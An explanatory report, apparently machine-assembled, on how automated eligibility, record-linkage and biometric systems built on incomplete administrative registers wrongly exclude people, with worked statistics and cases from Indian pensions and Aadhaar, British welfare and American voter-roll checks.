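# AI decision systems built on poor administrative data: failures, exclusion and oversight

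## Administrative records and the automated systems that use them

Administrative data are the records that public bodies keep to run services, such as records of births, pension claims, tax payments and land ownership. Governments increasingly use software that reads these records and then decides, or advises an official, who a person is, whether a household gets a benefit, or who owns a piece of land. Most of this software is simple. It may only check whether a household owns more than five acres, or apply a basic statistical formula, though governments now also use modern AI for some of this work. All of it depends on the records, which are often incomplete, out of date or badly copied.

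In an invented case, Kamala, a widow in an Indian village, drew a small monthly pension from her state government. Her family farmed 1.2 acres, but in 2012 a typist copying the village land book into a computer left out the decimal point, and the entry has shown 12 acres ever since. This did no harm for years because no other office looked at the entry. Then the pension department barred households with more than five acres from the pension and bought software to compare its list of pensioners with the land register every three months. The software marked Kamala ineligible, and the payment system, which was set to stop every marked case, stopped her pension. She found out at the bank. A pension clerk could see the reason on a screen but could not edit the land register. The land office could correct the entry after an application and a surveyor's visit, but it had no power over pensions.

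Nobody in the story broke a rule, and no AI was involved, but it is nobody's job to put the whole thing right. This is an accountability gap, a wrong decision that no identifiable official, agency or supplier has both the power and the duty to correct.

### Three kinds of register

A register is an official list of people, households or land parcels on which other decisions rely. Kamala's pension depended on two registers and the link between them.

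A national identity register lists residents and gives each one a number. India's register, Aadhaar, also holds fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. Other offices copy the number into their own databases, a step called seeding, which links, for example, a pension file to the same person's identity record. Britain has no such register, though the government plans to introduce a digital ID by the end of the current Parliament. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in *Rewiring the state* (2026), backed the decision not to make the ID mandatory but found its design, cost and scope uncertain.

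Welfare registers list the people who receive a benefit, or the households a government has surveyed to decide who should receive one. The information in them changes constantly as people move, marry, lose work and die.

In Indian land registers, the central entry is the record of rights, which gives a parcel's owner, area and use and any claims on it, such as a mortgage. The cadastral map is the official map of parcel boundaries, and it can disagree with the record of rights about where a field ends or how large it is. When someone sells or inherits land, an official has to change the owner's name in the register, a change called a mutation. Some states have introduced auto-mutation, in which the name changes without an inquiry. If Kamala's late husband's name had still been in the register, her family would have needed a mutation before it could prove that the land was theirs, even without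 the decimal point error.

### Why the records are thin

Thin data are records with missing people, missing fields, outdated entries or too little detail for the decision at hand. The same register can therefore be good enough for one use and useless for another, but governments rarely check whether an old register is good enough before putting it to a new use.

Some people are not in the register at all, which matters more as registration becomes the trigger for payment. In Estonia, parents find an offer of family benefits online within a week of a birth entering the population register, according to Adams's OECD study *Modernising Access to Social Protection*. This spares them a form, but the offer never reaches parents whose child's birth has not been registered. Canada automatically enrols older people in its basic pension if the government already holds enough data on them, such as their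 age and tax records. Close to half of new pensioners are enrolled this way, and the rest apply.

A default rule determines whether a system pays, waits, asks the person or stops paying when a record is missing or contradictory. Canada's rule is to ask. Kamala's pension department stopped paying. If it had asked her instead, she would have needed only an afternoon to correct the typing error.

Fields can also be missing because nobody thought to collect them or because collecting them seemed intrusive. Britain's welfare ministry, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), had this problem when it tried to check whether one of its fraud models treated groups of claimants differently. British equality law protects nine characteristics, including race, sex and disability. According to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), by the National Audit Office, the country's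 public spending watchdog, the department had enough data to test only one of the nine, age. It could also compare British and foreign nationals. The model sent too many claimants aged 45 and over and too many foreign nationals for review.

Out-of-date records are probably the most common data problem in welfare. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) notes that the department relies on claimants to report changes in their circumstances promptly and accurately, under complicated rules that can confuse both claimants and staff. People forget, or don't know that they should report something. The department estimates that it overpaid £2.0 billion in 2025-26 because of claimants' honest mistakes. Claimants' mistakes also left them £3.7 billion short of what they could have received. The official fraud and error statistics exclude this sum because claimants are not legally entitled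 to the higher amount until they report the change. On these figures, missing information cost claimants more than overpayments from honest mistakes cost the state, not counting fraud (a further £6.8 billion).

Digitising old records introduces new errors, because a person or machine has to interpret what is on the page. Decimal points are lost, digits are swapped and one name ends up with four spellings. In India the problem is worse when names are converted from a regional script into Roman letters, since there is often no single correct spelling. Even a small error may cause a program that requires exact matches to miss a record.

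Some offices use information that was collected for another purpose. Indian land registers grew out of the collection of land revenue and were meant to establish who owed the tax, so they can mislead a pension department that uses them to measure wealth. A program that looks only at area treats twelve acres of irrigated land the same as twelve acres of rock, and neither entry shows whether the owner farms the land, rents it out or has lost it to a relative.

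Sometimes an office has correct data and fails to use them. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) knows from its own records which benefits it pays to whom, yet it overpaid an estimated £62 million in 2025-26 by failing to count income from other benefits. In some instances it classed such cases as the claimant's error, a practice the National Audit Office (NAO) has objected to since 2018-19, and it seems right to. Old technology is part of the cause. The NAO found in 2025 that DWP's systems did not let staff see everything the department held about a claimant, and that government had no common standards for data. Parliament's science committee found outdated systems across the public sector that also made it hard to join up records.

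### Four jobs that software does

Software does four different jobs with these registers. People often call them all "the algorithm" or, more recently, "the AI", but they fail in different ways, so it helps to distinguish them.

Some automated systems verify identity through biometric authentication, which checks a fingerprint, iris or face against the national ID register before a person receives a service. For example, a customer collecting subsidised grain presses a finger on the shopkeeper's reader. The software scores how similar the scan is to the stored print and accepts or rejects the customer according to a fixed cut-off. Fingerprint matching traditionally compares the points where ridges end or fork, using long-established methods of statistical pattern recognition. Face matching now uses neural networks, a modern form of AI. With either method, a stricter cut-off keeps out more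 impostors but also rejects more legitimate users.

A second job is to work out whether entries in different databases refer to the same person, which is called entity resolution or record linkage. If both databases hold the same ID number, a fixed rule is enough, which is why governments put such effort into seeding databases with ID numbers. Without a shared number, the software has to compare names, birth dates and addresses and add up the evidence, usually with a statistical model and in newer products with machine learning (methods in which a program derives its own rules from past examples). Two women called Kamala Devi in one village are hard to tell apart with any of these methods.

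Some systems predict a trait that the register does not contain. Many poor countries, for example, have no reliable record of what people earn. A proxy means test uses a formula to predict a household's income or consumption from visible traits such as roof material. Statisticians fit the formula to a survey that measured consumption, and officials then apply it to everyone. The formula is traditionally a plain regression, but researchers have also tried machine learning. Rich countries predict other things. DWP uses a machine learning model to score requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. DWP's *Fairness assessment including statistical analysis* describes the model's purpose as identifying those at higher risk of fraud.

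The remaining job is reading documents such as scanned deeds, handwritten ledgers, payslips and old maps. Character-recognition programs have read printed text for decades, and modern AI has made it practical to read handwriting and forms with no fixed layout. This job gets the least attention of the four but can do the most lasting damage, because its output becomes the register entry that the other programs treat as correct. A machine can drop a decimal point as easily as the typist in Kamala's case did, and it can make such errors in many more villages in the same amount of time.

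A rule, such as Kamala's five-acre limit, normally turns the result of any of these into an action. Adams gives the example of a system that calculates a benefit rate from a formula in legislation, and puts it at one end of a range that runs to tools which predict and decide. A fixed rule like this has the great advantage that anyone can check it, but it cannot detect that 12 acres is an odd figure for a family on a widow's pension.

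### Systems that decide and systems that flag

Adams also classifies automated systems by how much of a decision they handle. A system may carry out a decision, recommend one, make a preliminary assessment, or do part of the fact-finding. For the person affected, the most important distinction is between deciding a case and flagging it. A flag marks a case that looks ineligible or suspicious and that someone should check or stop.

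Some automated systems make decisions themselves, while others flag cases for staff. Norway's child benefit system pays every eligible parent who gives birth in a Norwegian hospital, and no official considers the case. The British model for advance payments refers high-risk requests to a caseworker, who decides. DWP told the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee that over three years staff had reviewed and rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the model, which saved a little under £5 million.

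The two examples also involve opposite decisions. Few people would accept the same amount of checking for software that approves payments, which can waste public money, as for software that stops them, which can leave a household without food.

A flag can become a decision without anyone intending it, even in a system like Kamala's, which on paper only flagged cases. If payment stops while a case waits for a caseworker, the software has decided the case for those weeks. If the caseworker has four minutes per case and no information beyond what the software used, the software has arguably made the final decision.

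### Counting the mistakes

An exclusion error occurs when a programme refuses or drops an eligible person, and an inclusion error occurs when it accepts or keeps an ineligible one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pension list holds 1,000 households, that 800 of them are eligible, and that no eligible household is missing from the list. Software flags 100 households, and their payments stop.

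| | Software marks the household and payment stops | Software leaves the household alone and payment continues |
|---|---|---|
| Household is eligible | 40 (exclusion errors) | 760 (correct) |
| Household is ineligible | 60 (correct) | 140 (inclusion errors) |

The exclusion error rate is the share of all eligible people whom the programme refuses or drops, here 40 out of 800, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are ineligible, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Both figures describe the same decisions, and a minister may be tempted to quote whichever sounds better. Writers calculate inclusion error using different totals. The 140 ineligible households still receiving money are 70% of all ineligible households, but only about 16% of all households still receiving money.

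Real programmes seldom publish all four cells of the confusion matrix, and one cell is not enough to calculate a model's error rates. The 7,000 rejected advance requests, for example, are only the flags that staff upheld. Calculating the model's precision also requires the total number of requests it flagged.

The nearest thing to a live precision figure in British welfare comes from Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check existing Universal Credit claims that the department considers at risk of being incorrect. The National Audit Office found that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024-25 were wrong, while the department had expected 24%. The department also found errors in 24% of a random sample of claims that it checked for its annual statistics. Taken at face value, the targeting did worse than random selection, though the department fairly points out that the reviews look for larger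 errors, while the random sample counts any error of 10p or more. Even so, 80% of the reviewed claims were correct, and those claimants still had to go through a review. An incorrect claim also doesn't always mean an ineligible claimant. *Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the Welfare Benefits Unit, a British advice organisation, explains that a review may also concern someone whom the department pays too little.

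### How far the practice has spread

Adams, drawing on a questionnaire that the OECD sent to governments in 2023, found that AI other than chatbots was still rare in social protection and that other statistical methods were more common, but this finding is already dated. In the United States, Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that Florida's 2027 budget provides for an AI system to check eligibility for food assistance and that New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini model on how people submit information for unemployment claims. These projects come as stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks are about to add to the caseload in 2027. The same article warns that an eligible person can be removed because two applications show slightly different income figures.

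In Britain, the 2025 audit counted one machine learning model in use at DWP and four in development or testing. By November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the department was testing an AI model that picks Universal Credit claims for review. Staff made every decision, but researchers warned that the model could put some claimants at a disadvantage. In early October, a member of Parliament had asked how many claims AI or machine learning had referred for investigation each year, and what share of those referrals were justified. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That reply would still be accurate if a model chose which claims staff review and staff then decided whether to refer them.

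## How errors in records become wrong decisions

The standard statistical method for linking entries in two registers that share no ID number dates from 1969. Its arithmetic explains a lot about how sparse data lead to wrong decisions.

### Weighing the evidence for a match

*(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) recounts how the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the method by formalising an earlier approach by Newcombe and colleagues. The method needs two probabilities for each field. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when two records belong to the same person. The second, u, is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to Splink, free linkage software from Britain's Ministry of Justice, describes m as largely a measure of data quality, because typing errors and changes of name lower it, and u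 as a measure of coincidence.

When a field agrees, the software adds a weight of log₂(m/u) to the pair's score. Each point of weight doubles the odds that the records match. Suppose two records of the same person agree on surname 95% of the time (m = 0.95). If the surname is rare and only 1% of strangers share it (u = 0.01), agreement multiplies the odds by 95, a weight of about 6.6. If 10% of strangers share it (u = 0.1), agreement multiplies the odds by only 9.5, a weight of about 3.2. Disagreement lowers the score, by about 4.3 for the rare surname.

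The score also needs a starting point, because most pairs of records belong to different people. If a pension office is looking for one pensioner in a register of 100,000 residents that lists her once, the odds that a particular entry is hers are 1 to 99,999 before any comparison, which is a weight of −16.6. A matching birth date adds about 13.3, based on Splink's illustrative figures of 98% agreement among true matches and 10,000 possible dates. With the rare surname, the total is a little over 3, which means a 90% probability that the entry is hers. With the common surname, the total is just below zero and the probability is 48%, even though the records are accurate in both cases.

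Fellegi and Sunter proposed two cut-offs. The software links pairs of records that score above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and sends the rest to a clerk. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) explains that, for any chosen rates of false and missed matches, this rule sends the fewest pairs to clerks. An agency that doesn't use clerks has to either link or reject the doubtful pairs, and the rule doesn't determine how sure the agency should be before it suspends somebody's payment.

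This calculation can fail when records contain too little information. If the register gives only surnames, the software cannot identify the pensioner with the rare surname, because about a thousand other residents share it. A recorded birth date can also be nearly useless, since officials often enter 1 January or the first of the month when they don't know the real date. If one resident in 100 shares the pensioner's recorded date, the weight for a matching date falls from 13.3 to 6.6 and the probability falls from 90% to about 9%. Software that assumes one in 10,000 will still report 90% and will link her to strangers.

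Varied spellings cause both missed and false matches. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) notes that names in different scripts, abbreviated names and names in the wrong field all count as disagreements, even when both records describe the same person. In the pensioner's case, one misspelling of the rare surname would lower the score by almost 11 points, enough to lose a true match. Designers usually respond by counting similar spellings as agreement. More strangers then appear to share a surname, so u rises and agreement is worth less. If nobody re-estimates u, the software overstates the evidence and links records that belong to different people.

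Adding the weights also assumes that the fields are independent, given whether the two records match. Records of relatives often violate this assumption. Two sisters-in-law in one house share a surname, an address and often a phone number, and the model treats these as three separate pieces of evidence for a match, although all three reflect the women living in one household.

### Three hundred votes for one

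Welfare departments also use entity resolution, notably in the Indian state of Telangana, but an unusually careful measurement of false matches comes from American elections. Each state keeps its own voter roll, and people who move often leave an old registration behind. Public rolls consistently give only first name, last name and date of birth. In *One Person, One Vote*, Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) used only these three fields to try to estimate how many people voted twice in the 2012 presidential election.

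The researchers started with a commercial file of 126 million vote records and found that 14% had a birthday on the first of a month, more than four times what chance would produce. They dropped those records, along with seven states where many fathers and sons seemed to share a birth date, and kept 104 million. In this cleaned file, 763,133 pairs of records had the same first name, last name and date of birth. For each name and birth year, the researchers estimated how many pairs would match by chance, allowing for patterns such as women called June being born in June. Subtracting these chance matches left about 21,700 apparent double votes. The other 97% of pairs were two different people who had each voted once.

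Even the estimate of 21,700 double votes is probably too high, because a clerk who ticks the wrong line in a poll book can make it look as if someone voted twice. An error rate of 1.3% would account for nearly all of them, and the researchers found a rate of about 1% in Philadelphia's poll books. The choice of model mattered even more, since an older method with cruder assumptions about names and birthdays gave an estimate of about 200,000 from the same records.

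The researchers then examined a list that officials actually used. In 2012, Crosscheck, a consortium of states, sent Iowa 100,140 pairs of registrations that matched on name and birth date. For 34,900 pairs, both states had the last four digits of the voter's Social Security number. The digits agreed in 25,987 pairs and differed in 8,913, so about a quarter of these matches were false. The other 65% of the list could not be checked this way.

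Matches on the same three fields were wrong 97% of the time in one exercise and about 26% in the other. Duplicate registrations are common because Americans move a lot, while double votes are very rare, so how far an official can trust a match depends on which of the two they are looking for.

Correct matches also led to bad decisions. Crosscheck advised states to cancel the older registration in a confirmed pair, and Indiana told its registrars to do something similar with fewer checks. But among the 25,987 confirmed pairs, only seven people had voted on both registrations, while 2,542 had voted on the older one alone. Cancelling the older registrations would have impeded more than 300 legitimate votes for each double vote prevented. Some of these voters may have moved away and come back. Another cause was the registration date, which in some states is the day a person first registered and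 in others the day somebody last changed the entry. The pairs that Iowa could check were not a random sample, but Goel and colleagues concluded that the policy would still impede many more legitimate votes than it prevented double votes, even if double voting were five to ten times as common.

### Rare problems produce mostly wrong flags

The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait a system looks for. Suppose a programme has 1,000,000 claimants and the base rate of ineligibility is 1%. A system catches 90% of the ineligible claimants, which is 9,000 people, and wrongly flags 2% of the other 990,000, which is 19,800. Its precision is 9,000 out of 28,800, or 31%, so more than two thirds of the people it flags are entitled to their money. The supplier could still truthfully advertise the system as 98% accurate, since it classifies 979,200 of the million claimants correctly.

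Changing only the base rate changes the precision drastically:

| Claimants who are ineligible | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 18,000 | 83% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 19,980 | 4% |

A pilot in a district with a lot of fraud can make software look much better than it will be nationally. Precision also tends to fall as a programme removes ineligible claimants, even if the software is no worse than before.

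A real case from Texas falls at the bottom end of this table. In 2025 the state ran its list of more than 18 million registered voters through SAVE, a federal system that looks people up in government citizenship records, and SAVE flagged 2,724 of them as potential noncitizens. *Texas officials announce charges, investigations related to noncitizen voting* (Contreras, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the state had confirmed that 578 of the flagged voters were citizens and had referred 117 cases for investigation. Those 578 errors amount to only about one registered voter in 31,000, but noncitizens on the roll are so rare that the errors still made up at least 21% of the flags.

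### When several records must all be right

A single payment often depends on several records. To draw a pension, a claimant might need a correct birth date, a name that matches the ID register, an ID number linked to the right pension file, a working bank account and a recorded landholding below the limit. Suppose each of these is right for 97% of eligible people and the errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is 0.97^5, or about 86%, so roughly 14% of eligible people fail, even though the office responsible for each record can report an error rate of only 3%.

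This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, so that a wrong birth date doesn't change the chance that the bank account is wrong too. In practice, errors cluster. The failure rate must lie between 3%, if the same 3% of people have all five records wrong, and 15%, if no one has more than one error.

A more realistic case lies between these extremes. Suppose one household in ten is badly documented, with a 21% chance of error in each record, while the other nine have a 1% chance. The average error rate is still 3%. About 11% of households now fail, down from 14%, but 69% of the badly documented households fail, against 5% of the rest. The badly documented households make up about 60% of all failures. Many of them also have more than one record to repair, at more than one office, and they receive no money until they have repaired them all.

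Accepting alternative evidence reduces wrongful exclusion. If either of two documents is enough, and each is correct for 97% of people, only about 0.1% have no correct document, again assuming independent errors. The gain is smaller when errors cluster, because a family without one document often lacks the other.

### Whose records are thin

Some groups are more likely than others to have wrong records, as SAVE's mistakes show. An investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the system first checks Social Security data, which are often out of date for people born abroad, since many immigrants get a Social Security number well before they become citizens. An entry that is never updated will still show the right citizenship for a person born in the United States, but it will wrongly list a naturalised citizen as a foreigner. In Boone County, Missouri, one of the flagged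 voters had registered at his own naturalisation ceremony, with help from the county clerk's staff.

Researchers can measure linkage errors more exactly in hospital data, because they can sometimes check the software's links against a trustworthy patient number. Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015) did this for 166,406 admissions of children to intensive care in Britain in *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*. They tested the software England uses to link hospital records, whose fixed rules require exact agreement on sex and date of birth, plus a match on other details such as postcode. It joined different patients in only 0.2% of the cases where it could have done so, but it missed 4.1% of true matches.

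Black patients had about four times the odds of a false match that White patients had, though this estimate is rough, with a plausible range from about two to nine. They also had 3.6 times the odds of a missed match. The same patients had more of both errors, even though strict rules tend to miss more people and loose rules tend to merge more. Patients with missing area data, typically because they had no recorded postcode, had about three times the odds of a missed match. Poverty by itself did not have this effect, as children from the most deprived areas had slightly lower odds of a missed match than children from the least deprived.

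The wider literature is mixed. Of fourteen studies comparing ethnic groups in the review *Data Linkage*, seven reported lower linkage rates for minorities and five found no difference. In one Australian study, the records of Australian-born mothers linked less well because more of these mothers used private hospitals that did not record full names. This suggests that poor records cause the errors, and that minorities are harmed when their records are the poor ones. *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data* reports similar evidence. When English hospital software linked babies to their mothers, errors were more common among sicker, smaller and non-White babies, and records with missing values were less likely to link.

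In the most recent large test, *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the Fellegi–Sunter method to four Indiana health databases and had people review 62,000 pairs of records by hand. The software found between 70% and 97% of true matches, depending on the age group. Much of that spread came from differences between the databases, such as how each one wrote birth dates, and accuracy was lowest where fields were missing or contradictory. Race and ethnicity were the fields most often missing, and an auditor would need them to check whether the software treats groups alike.

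Blank fields do not have to count against a person. Barboi and colleagues used a version of the method that ignores missing fields, and the Australian Bureau of Statistics gives them a weight of their own. Either approach is better than treating a blank as a disagreement, but a person with few completed fields still has less evidence in their favour. Filling the blanks with predictions creates a different problem. Because of regression towards the mean, a formula that estimates missing incomes tends to overestimate those of the poorest people.

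An average error rate can hide all of this. In the base-rate example, the system wrongly flagged 2% of eligible claimants. Suppose that average combines a rate of 1% for nine tenths of the population with 11% for the remaining tenth, whose records are worse. There are still 19,800 wrong flags and overall precision is still 31%, but precision is 48% for the majority and 8% for the others. A caseworker who has learned that about a third of flags are right will be far too suspicious of people flagged in the second group.

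### The default rule decides who gets hurt

A wrong flag does no harm until somebody acts on it. Suppose each of the 28,800 flagged claimants in the earlier example receives £100 a month and checking takes two months. If payments continue during the checks, the programme pays £1.8 million to 9,000 ineligible people. If payments stop, 19,800 eligible people go without £3.96 million. Back pay may make up the sum later, but they still have rent to pay while they wait. If the department asks claimants for proof and stops paying only those who don't answer, the harm depends on how many eligible people miss the letter. If 20% miss it, 3,960 eligible people lose their payments.

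Several authorities received the same kind of flag from SAVE and applied different default rules, which is close to a natural experiment. Missouri's secretary of state told counties to bar flagged voters from voting while the state checked them. Texas told counties to investigate, send notices to anyone whose citizenship they couldn't confirm, and remove those who did not reply. The election board in the city of St. Louis changed nobody's status, on its attorney's advice. Dee Wilcher, a clerk in Anderson County, Texas, told reporters, "I give them many chances; I don't just expire them right away".

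Missouri's rule was the harshest, and the state imposed it before the data were ready. When the state sent out revised lists in January 2026, the number of flagged voters fell from 691 to 133 in St. Louis County and from 74 to 33 in Boone County. Wherever officials had followed the rule, citizens had lost the ability to vote because of an error that better data corrected within weeks.

Asking flagged people to respond before removing them is gentler, but it treats a failure to reply as evidence against them. In Denton County, Texas, SAVE flagged 84 voters. Twelve proved that they were citizens. Another fourteen had said on their forms that they weren't, so the election office was at fault for registering them. The other 58 gave no clear answer. Frank Phillips, the county's elections administrator, removed those who missed the deadline, as the state required, but worried that some were eligible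 voters.

The state could have asked the Texas Department of Public Safety about the flagged voters instead of asking the voters themselves. The department issues driving licences and requires proof of citizenship from people who register to vote there. When Travis County inquired, it learned that 11 of its 97 flagged voters had already given that proof. *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the state did not tell counties to reinstate such voters until July 2026.

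The federal official in charge of SAVE said that states must decide how to use its results. The Texas secretary of state's office said it had not reviewed the results because it is not an investigative agency. The counties had to investigate, but often did not know that the proof existed. This is the same accountability gap as in Kamala's village, but across three levels of government instead of two departments.

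### Corrections that stay where they are made

Registers copy data from one another, and a correction in one does not automatically reach the others. Suppose four databases hold copies of a record and each has a 90% chance of receiving a correction. All four receive it only 66% of the time, so about a third of corrections leave at least one copy wrong. This again assumes that each copy is corrected independently, and here real systems may well do worse, because many have no way to send corrections.

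A correction can also be lost if it changes the decision but not the record. If the pension clerk had only overridden Kamala's flag, her pension would have resumed, but the next quarterly comparison would have used the same 12-acre figure and stopped it again. A fixed set of rules run again on unrepaired records will flag the same 19,800 eligible people and miss the same 1,000 ineligible ones.

Sometimes a system gives a wrong answer even though the organisation running it holds the correct record. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs SAVE, holds some of the most accurate citizenship records, but SAVE could not search them without an immigration ID number, which election offices do not collect. Adding passport data corrected some of the errors. In Missouri, SAVE marked a voter as a noncitizen in October but as a citizen in a later search. The voter's citizenship had not changed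 between the searches. The result changed because SAVE was using a different set of databases.

Checking records against a second source helps only if that source is more accurate. Jane Nelson, the Texas secretary of state, acknowledged in a letter reported by The Texas Tribune (2026) that some state driving licence records also misstate people's current citizenship. In 2019, Texas announced that 95,000 registered voters were potential noncitizens, but many turned out to be naturalised citizens flagged because of outdated data, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). The state settled a lawsuit over that list, and in 2025 it ran its whole voter roll through a different system that also had outdated data.

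### Numbers the theory cannot supply

Most of the rates in these calculations, including the 2% and the 97%, are assumptions. The formulas show how a given error rate leads to wrong decisions, but they can't show the rate in any real register, and agencies' own figures can mislead. In early 2026, ProPublica and The Texas Tribune surveyed Texas counties that had checked their SAVE flags and found that more than 5% of the flagged voters had proved to be citizens. By September, the state's own confirmations had raised the figure to at least 21%. It rose because officials had checked more of the flags, not because the flags had become less accurate. These checks don't show how many noncitizens SAVE missed, because nobody investigated the voters it didn't flag. Measuring the real rates requires taking a sample of both flagged and unflagged records and comparing each one with the person or land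 it describes.

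## Audits and surveys of national identity registers

Most public evidence on national identity registers comes from an audit of the Indian ID authority's files, lawsuits in Uganda and Kenya, and surveys that ask people whether they have an ID, rather than from checking a sample of entries against real people. The software in these systems matches fingerprints and irises by statistical pattern recognition. The later decisions usually follow simple rules, such as refusing a grant to anyone without a card.

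### People without proof of identity

About 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to World Bank figures in Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*. The estimate was 850 million for 2021 and more than a billion for 2017. The Bank changed its methods and data sources before it published the 2021 figure, according to Biometric Update's *Global estimate for people without ID reduced to 850M*, so some of the fall may not reflect people receiving an ID.

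The World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset 2021* (2024) describes how the Bank built the 2021 estimate. For adults, it combined data from ID authorities with answers to survey questions on ID ownership, asked alongside the Global Findex, its survey of how people use financial services.

More than half of the people without an ID in 2021 were children whose births were unregistered, according to the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*. Most lived in Sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. In low-income countries, women were 8 percentage points less likely than men to have an ID. Adults in these countries were also less likely to have one if they were under 25, poor, rural or out of the workforce, or had at most primary schooling.

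When the survey asked adults in low-income countries why they had no ID, 46% mentioned the documents they would need, 44% the distance to a registration point and 40% the cost. At least 90 of 175 countries require everyone to show a birth certificate when they register for an ID, so a child whose birth goes unregistered may well become an adult who cannot get one. At least 60 countries offer another way to register.

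These surveys probably undercount people without an ID. Interviewers usually start from lists of households, which leave out people who live on the street, in camps or in settlements that no census has recorded. Phone surveys may miss even more, since nearly 40% of people without an ID reported trouble getting a SIM card or phone service. ID authorities' own data can overcount ID holders if they include cards whose holders have died. India's authority had generated 1.29 billion Aadhaar numbers by March 2021, equal to about 94% of the projected population, but it counted only 1.25 billion of them, or 91%, as live.

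*Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) cites a large, independent national survey from 2019 in which 95% of adults and 75% of children had Aadhaar. Coverage was much lower in some states. In 2021 the authority's own figures put it below 70% in Assam and Nagaland and below 50% in Meghalaya. A person who tells an interviewer that they have an ID may also have the wrong birth date in the register.

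### How duplicate detection works

A national ID system makes two kinds of biometric comparison. When someone collects a benefit, the software compares their scan with the one record stored under their number. When someone enrols, it has to compare their scan with every record in the register to check that they are not already registered. ID authorities call this one-to-many search de-duplication.

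Biometric matching software can make two kinds of error. In a false match, it treats scans from two people as coming from one person, and in a false non-match, it fails to recognise two scans of the same person. Either error can hurt an honest person, depending on the task. At a ration shop, a false non-match turns away a genuine customer. At enrolment, a false match rejects a genuine newcomer as a duplicate, while a false non-match lets somebody register twice.

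False matches accumulate because the search compares each newcomer with everyone on the register. If each comparison has a chance f of a false match and the register holds N people, the chance that a newcomer falsely matches at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)^N, assuming that the comparisons are independent. If f is one in a billion and the register holds 1.1 billion people, the search would wrongly stop about 67% of newcomers. To wrongly stop only one in 1,000, it would need an f of about one in a trillion. A single fingerprint carries far too little information for that, which is a good reason to collect ten fingerprints and two iris scans, as India does.

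The same software also wrongly stops a larger share of newcomers as a register grows. If the chance of a false match, f, is one in a trillion per comparison, a register of 10 million people wrongly stops one newcomer in 100,000. At 1.1 billion people, it stops about one in 900. A pilot can therefore show almost no errors in a system that will wrongly turn away about 600,000 people by the time it has enrolled 1.1 billion.

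The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) checks for duplicate enrolments in stages. It first compares names and other personal details, then searches fingerprints and irises using software from three companies. If one company's system finds a duplicate, another company's system checks it, and staff review the case before UIDAI rejects anyone. By March 2019, 1.11 billion people had received a number after the automated search, and another 8.9 million had received one through the manual process after the software rejected their biometrics. India's national auditor took the 8.9 million cases as a sign of flaws in the suppliers' work. Without the manual check, the software would have refused roughly one in 125 of the people who received a number, although some of the 8.9 million may have been duplicates whom staff let through.

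### The audit of India's Aadhaar authority

The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021) covers 2014-15 to 2018-19, with some figures updated to March 2021. It reached Parliament in April 2022, on the last day of the budget session (Bhattacharjee, 2022). The auditors worked from files at UIDAI's headquarters, its technology centre and all but one of its regional offices, and from UIDAI's answers to their questions.

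UIDAI had cancelled about 475,000 duplicate numbers by November 2019, or roughly 145 a day since the first enrolment. The total is only about one number in 2,600, and the auditors were more worried about how UIDAI learned of the duplicates. UIDAI said that an automated process found and removed them, but it gave no details of how often the process ran or how many it caught. Residents had reported 5,388 cases to the Bengaluru regional office alone over five years. That office's records also included different people whose numbers had the same biometric data.

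UIDAI told the auditors that its biometric de-duplication was 99.9% accurate, though slightly less so for people with poor biometrics. It is unclear what the 99.9% means. If it means that one repeat applicant in 1,000 gets through, 475,000 duplicates would imply an implausible 475 million attempts to enrol twice. Many of the duplicates must therefore have come from poor scans or from somewhere other than the biometric search. One possible source is children under five, whose fingerprints and irises UIDAI does not scan. By March 2019 it had issued about 115 million numbers to them based on a photograph, personal details and a parent's number.

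Children enrolled before the age of five have to supply biometrics after they turn five and again at fifteen. UIDAI deactivates the number of anyone who is more than two years late, and by November 2019 it had deactivated about 4.1 million for this reason. The auditors suspected that some of these children had enrolled again.

The scans of adults were often bad too. If four attempts to capture someone's biometrics failed, the operator could use "forced capture" to enrol the person with whatever the machine had recorded. UIDAI defended this, reasonably, as a way to include people who would otherwise have been sent home without a number. But all of that person's later checks then relied on a poor scan. By UIDAI's own figures, 74% to 76% of fingerprint checks succeeded in 2019-20, though people who fail once can try again. Researchers have used randomised trials to test whether such failures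 cause people to lose their food rations.

In 2020, nearly ten years after the first enrolment, UIDAI also did not know how many of its entries lacked supporting documents. Until July 2016 a contractor collected people's paper proofs of identity, address and birth date for scanning, and some never arrived. If someone later disputes an entry, the evidence that could settle the dispute may be missing.

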